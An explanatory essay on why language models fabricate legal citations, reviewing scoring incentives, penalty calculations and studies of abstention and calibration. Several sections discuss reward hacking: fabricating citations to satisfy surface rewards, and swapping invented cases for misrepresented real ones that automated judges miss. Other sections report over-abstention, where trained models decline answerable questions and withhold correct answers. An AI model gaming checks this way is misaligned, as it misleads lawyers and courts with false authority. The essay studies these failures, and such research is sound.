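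This argument does not fully explain invented citations. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the paper, points out that models often invent references even though other texts usually mention a published work many times. It suggests that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. In law, rarity and unreliable storage may both contribute, since some trial court decisions are hardly ever cited again.

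The second stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant and should remove many of these errors. But developers compare models on tests that mark each answer right or wrong. On such a test, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a model with a 5% chance of naming the right case gains 0.05 points on average by guessing and risks nothing. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and one gives partial credit.

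### Making a wrong answer cost more

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect:

*average score = p − (1 − p) × L*

For answering to pay only when *p* is above a threshold *t*, the penalty has to be:

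*L = t ÷ (1 − t)*

A 90% threshold therefore needs a penalty of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 points.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | 1 point (50% threshold) | 3 points (75%) | 9 points (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Even a 90% threshold is too low for a legal brief. If a model included 20 citations and was exactly 90% sure of each, two would be false on average. Limiting a model to one false citation in 2,000 would require a penalty of about 2,000 points per error.

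In the 2026 paper, the researchers gave 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models, all since replaced by newer ones. The paper reports each model's accuracy and its score with a one-point penalty, and the other columns below are calculated from those two numbers. The researchers did not tell the models about a penalty in this part of the test.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, 1-point penalty | Score, 9-point penalty |
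|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | −3.5 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | −3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | −2.3 |

Claude Opus 4.5 scores far below the others on accuracy because it declined a third of the questions. Subtracting one point for each wrong answer puts it slightly ahead of GPT-5 and Grok 4.

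The researchers also tried a simple safeguard: asking the model the same question twice and keeping the answer only if the two replies agreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised the score with a one-point penalty for wrong answers from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard, even though it made the model more trustworthy.

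### Objections to the remedy

The experiment changed the questions and the scoring but did not retrain any model. It therefore supports the claim that accuracy tests discourage safeguards, but it does not measure how much less models would hallucinate if developers trained and selected them with penalties.

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A lawyer who asks for supporting cases doesn't specify a nine-point penalty for a false one. They also concede that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. These categories suit a question about someone's birthday much better than a brief, in which one paragraph may contain a real case, a slightly altered quotation and an overstated holding.

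Models may also answer too often even when they are told the penalty for a wrong answer. The four leading models declined more often as the penalty rose, but with penalties of three and nine points, each would have scored higher by declining every question.

Smaller models did worse. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models. With a stated threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised that to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The wording affected how often the models declined far more than the threshold did, so a model that often declines has not necessarily learned when it should.

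### Naboulsi's study of fabricated citations

If training rewards answers that look well supported, it might teach models to fabricate citations, because a fake citation scores as well as a real one unless somebody checks it. This would be a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for the real goal while doing worse on the goal itself.

Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, registering the hypotheses and methods before querying any model. The 900 questions were split equally among American federal case law, science and medicine. In each field, a third asked about well-known works, a third about obscure but real ones, and a third about things for which no correct citation exists.

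Twelve open models answered every question without search. They came from three families, with four versions from each. The first, the base version, had only been through pretraining. The second had also been through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. The third had learned from comparisons between better and worse answers as well, and the fourth was the finished release.

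Each model answered every question under four prompts, for a total of 43,200 answers. One prompt was neutral, one asked for at least two citations, one said that admitting uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, and one asked for a long answer without mentioning sources.

On the obscure but real works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the finished ones. Asking for citations had an even more striking effect:

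| Models | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for citations | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points, or by 42.5 points on the legal questions alone. Answer length doesn't explain the difference, because only about 45% of the post-trained models' answers contained fabrications when the prompt asked for a long answer.

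One base model cited anything in only 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for its post-trained version, so the low rates for base models don't show that they left out citations they were unsure of. When Naboulsi added three more models, the difference shrank to 41.5 points, partly because the new base model, Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked for citations, like the post-trained models.

The study also counted an answer as bad if even one citation was fabricated, so a model that cites more will look worse even if its citations are just as reliable. Adjusting for the number of citations made the effect considerably smaller but did not remove it.

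### The failed prediction and the weak legal checks

Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most for obscure but real works, where a model is unlikely to have memorized the source and fabrication offers the greatest advantage. Instead, fabrication rose about as steeply for well-known works. With the original 12 models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With 15 models, the chance was 83%, and the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

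The measurements are also rough. A language model with web search judged the citations that an automatic lookup had failed to confirm. Naboulsi, the only person who checked the results by hand, found that the system caught 78% of fabricated citations and that 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. Only 12 of 20 citations that the lookup had marked as real were confirmed, so Naboulsi had the language model re-examine thousands of them. Without that correction, the 47.8-point difference would be 33.5 points, which is still large.

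The legal checks were the weakest because the judge could not use CourtListener and settled almost half of the legal citations with a single search. A search can confirm that a case name exists without confirming the volume and page, so the study probably missed many case-name mismatches. The judge labelled none of the 40,840 citations as a real work used for a false claim. It is hard to believe there were none, so the study provides no usable evidence about misrepresented authority.

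### Does reward hacking explain the results?

The rewards used in training may explain some fabricated citations. Naboulsi built a simple program that scored answers on surface features, such as the number of citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It scored the post-trained model's answer higher than the base model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% when both answers had the same number of citations. A reward that counted citations would therefore favour the models that fabricate more. But the program was apparently trained on examples of base and post-trained answers, so its scores show that the number of citations distinguishes the two, not that any developer's reward depended on that number.

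Most of the rise in fabrication had already occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning. This fits reward hacking less well, because at that stage the model only imitates examples and has no reward to exploit. Instruction-following could also produce the same pattern, since a post-trained model asked for two citations will supply two, whether or not it has learned any real ones.

Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that researchers would have to vary the training reward to settle the question. They could train two copies of one model, rewarding the first for every citation and the second only for citations that exist. If the first copy fabricated many more citations, the difference in reward would be the cause. The study did not test any leading commercial models, so its rates don't apply to GPT-6 or Claude.

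Telling the models in this study that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation cut the share of answers with any citation from 68% to 32%. Whatever the cause, lawyers can give similar instructions in their own prompts. A request for "more cases", like Schwartz's in *Mata*, may increase the risk of a fabricated citation.

### Rewarding abstention

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The most direct way to train a model to leave out a citation it is unsure of is to score "I don't know" above a wrong answer.

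Models trained only for correct answers can get worse at declining to answer. *AbstentionBench (2025)* tested models on questions that lack a definite answer, contain a false assumption or leave out necessary information. Training models to reason step by step made them more accurate on ordinary questions but worse at abstaining. Larger models were no better at abstaining. On mathematics problems with missing information, however, more accurate models also abstained better.

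*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining than the ordinary versions of the same models. The reasoning models produced at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones. Rewarding efficient reasoning improved abstention. Legal developers therefore can't assume that a model that reasons better about law will also be better at abstaining when it has no case to cite.

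Training a model to abstain more reliably may not take much data. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) trained a model on a single unanswerable question. One copy of the model received a two-sentence instruction to abstain, and the other was trained to imitate it without the instruction. Before training, the model often answered questions even after its reasoning had identified them as unanswerable. Training made this almost ten times rarer, apparently without affecting refusals of dangerous requests.

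Many invented citations, however, come in response to questions with nothing visibly wrong with them, such as a request for cases on whether bankruptcy pauses a deadline. The model then has to detect a gap in its own knowledge, which is harder than spotting a defect in the question.

Moon tried to train this ability into OLMo 3 7B, using stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. At the 50% threshold, the trained model answered 31% of the questions. At 30%, a threshold it had not been trained on, it should have answered more but answered only 17%. A second version, trained on four thresholds, was more consistent. In both versions, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" largely undid the training. At a threshold of 75%, that line raised the first version's answer rate from 1% to more than 93%. A lawyer who asked such a model for a short list of authorities could unknowingly have the same effect.

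### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Another approach is to have the model state the probability that its answer is right, then subtract the squared difference between that probability and the outcome from its score. The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose 60% of a model's citations are real. If it states 60% each time, it loses 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 points on average. If it overstates its confidence and says 95% each time, it loses 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.36 points on average.

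Jev, the most cautious model in Demir's test, learned from a reward of this general kind, but it also rejected many questions that had a right answer.

A model can also come close to a calibration target without learning which of its answers are doubtful. Moon trained OLMo 3 to state confidence levels calculated from its earlier performance. Two of the three trained copies stated 29% confidence for about 99% of their answers. The method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B.

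Calibration may not transfer to new material either. Moon adjusted the models' confidence using one set of trivia questions, then had them answer questions from a second set only when their adjusted confidence exceeded 75%. They scored worse than they would have by declining every question. Similarly, a model calibrated on famous Supreme Court cases could be badly overconfident about obscure trial court decisions, where it most needs to be cautious.

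### Putting a citation check in the reward

During training, developers could also check every citation against a case database and penalize the model for ones that don't exist. The closest evidence comes from checks made while a model writes an answer, not during training. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a web address works, and let them correct their own citations. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept proposing addresses the tool had already rejected.

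Those results suggest that capable models can respond well to a simple existence check, and a case lookup is about as simple. But the lookup doesn't test whether the case supports the point it is cited for. Suppose a user wants authority for a point that no court has accepted. The reward gives 1 point for a citation that passes the check, subtracts 9 for one that fails, and gives 0 for no citation.

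| What the model writes | Reward for existence | Reward for existence and exact quotation |
|---|---|---|
| An invented case | −9 | −9 |
| A real case with a false quotation | +1 | −9 |
| A real case, quoted accurately, that does not support the point | +1 | +1 |
| No citation | 0 | 0 |

Under either reward, the honest answer never scores highest, so the model would learn to replace an invented case with a real one that it misrepresents, which is harder for an opponent or a judge to notice. This is a prediction based on the incentives, and none of the studies above tested it.

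No simple program can decide whether a case supports a point, but training could use a second language model as an imperfect judge. With a nine-point penalty, citing a misrepresented case lowers the model's expected score if the judge catches more than 10% of such cases. The judge must also wrongly reject fewer than 10% of good citations, or the model will learn to cite nothing. In Verma's best result for valid citations in briefs, 5.4% were wrongly flagged, which would be within that limit. GPT-4o wrongly flagged about half, which would not.

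These thresholds are optimistic because they assume that the automated judge's mistakes are random. Training would steer the model towards the misstatements the judge tends to miss. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend that experts confirm an automated judge's labels for high-risk claims, which is expensive but would help find these misstatements. They also note that a case can support a point partly or by inference, and that a lawyer may properly argue for a change in the law. An automated judge that accepted only direct support would discourage legitimate arguments by analogy.

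Another problem is that the CourtListener database lacks many unpublished decisions. If the reward treated citations to them as false, the model would learn not to cite them. Giving zero points to citations missing from the database would avoid this, but the model would then face no penalty for inventing a Westlaw number.

### Training on retrieval and exact quotation

Developers can also train a model to answer only from documents it has retrieved and to copy quotations word for word. A program can check both by comparing the answer with the retrieved text. But as Kalai and colleagues point out, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful.

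Training a retrieval model to decline in that situation can stop it from giving many good answers. *DeclineCraft* (2026) compared two models trained this way, Trust-Align 3B and 7B, with the models they were trained from.

| | 3B: before → after | 7B: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions correctly declined | 35.7% → 89.3% | 57.0% → 89.7% |
| Accuracy | 49.1% → 22.7% | 57.9% → 24.5% |

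After training, both models attempted fewer than half of the answerable questions. The original 3B model had correctly answered 43% of the questions that its trained version declined, so the training suppressed many correct answers along with the wrong ones. These are small models, and a larger one might be better at telling the two apart. Still, if a legal research tool withheld half of the real authorities, lawyers would go back to a chatbot that always answers.

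A reward for exact quotation would target the false quotations in *Fletcher* and *Farris*, but it would not stop a model from quoting selectively. A model could quote "their interests coincide" from *Deepwater Horizon*, leave out the second half of the court's test, and receive the full reward while misstating the law.

### Do court filings show this substitution?

Judge Elrod's impression is that the problem now often involves real cases, and in 42% of recorded matters a real authority did not support the claim. Training that replaced invented cases with misrepresented ones would produce this pattern, but so would retrieval and quick lookups before filing.

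The share of misrepresented cases can also rise without any substitution. Suppose filings contain 60 invented cases and 40 misrepresented ones. If the invented cases fall to 20 and the misrepresented ones stay at 40, the misrepresented share rises from 40% to 67%.

Some evidence counts against the training explanation. Misrepresented authorities were already common in the *Mata* filing in 2023. GPT-5.1 also invented citations more often than the best 2024 version of GPT-4o, which would be odd if OpenAI had trained GPT-5.1 with an effective check that citations exist. Most of the filings from late May 2026 with subtler errors also contained something fabricated.

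A fair test would give successive models the same legal requests and count the invented cases and the misrepresented real cases in each document. The results would suggest that one error was replacing the other only if misrepresented cases increased as invented ones decreased. Even then, researchers would have to test the models without search to separate the effect of training from that of retrieval.

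### What developers report

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining when they are uncertain. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's guidance ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify by how much. Those margins determine how sure a model should be before it cites a case, as the penalty calculation shows.

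Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks, says hallucination is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6. It also says that Sonnet 5 falls short of Anthropic's more capable recent models on alignment generally. A lawyer can't tell from this general improvement how often the model invents a case or misstates a holding.

Outside tests suggest that Google's newer models decline far more of the questions they can't answer than an earlier generation did. In the test by Kalai and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer to nearly every question it did not get right. In a later test by Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon did so for only 11% of such questions. The two tests used different questions and instructions, so the size of the change is uncertain, but Gemini 4 Carbon's result shows that a leading model can decline most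 of the questions it can't answer.
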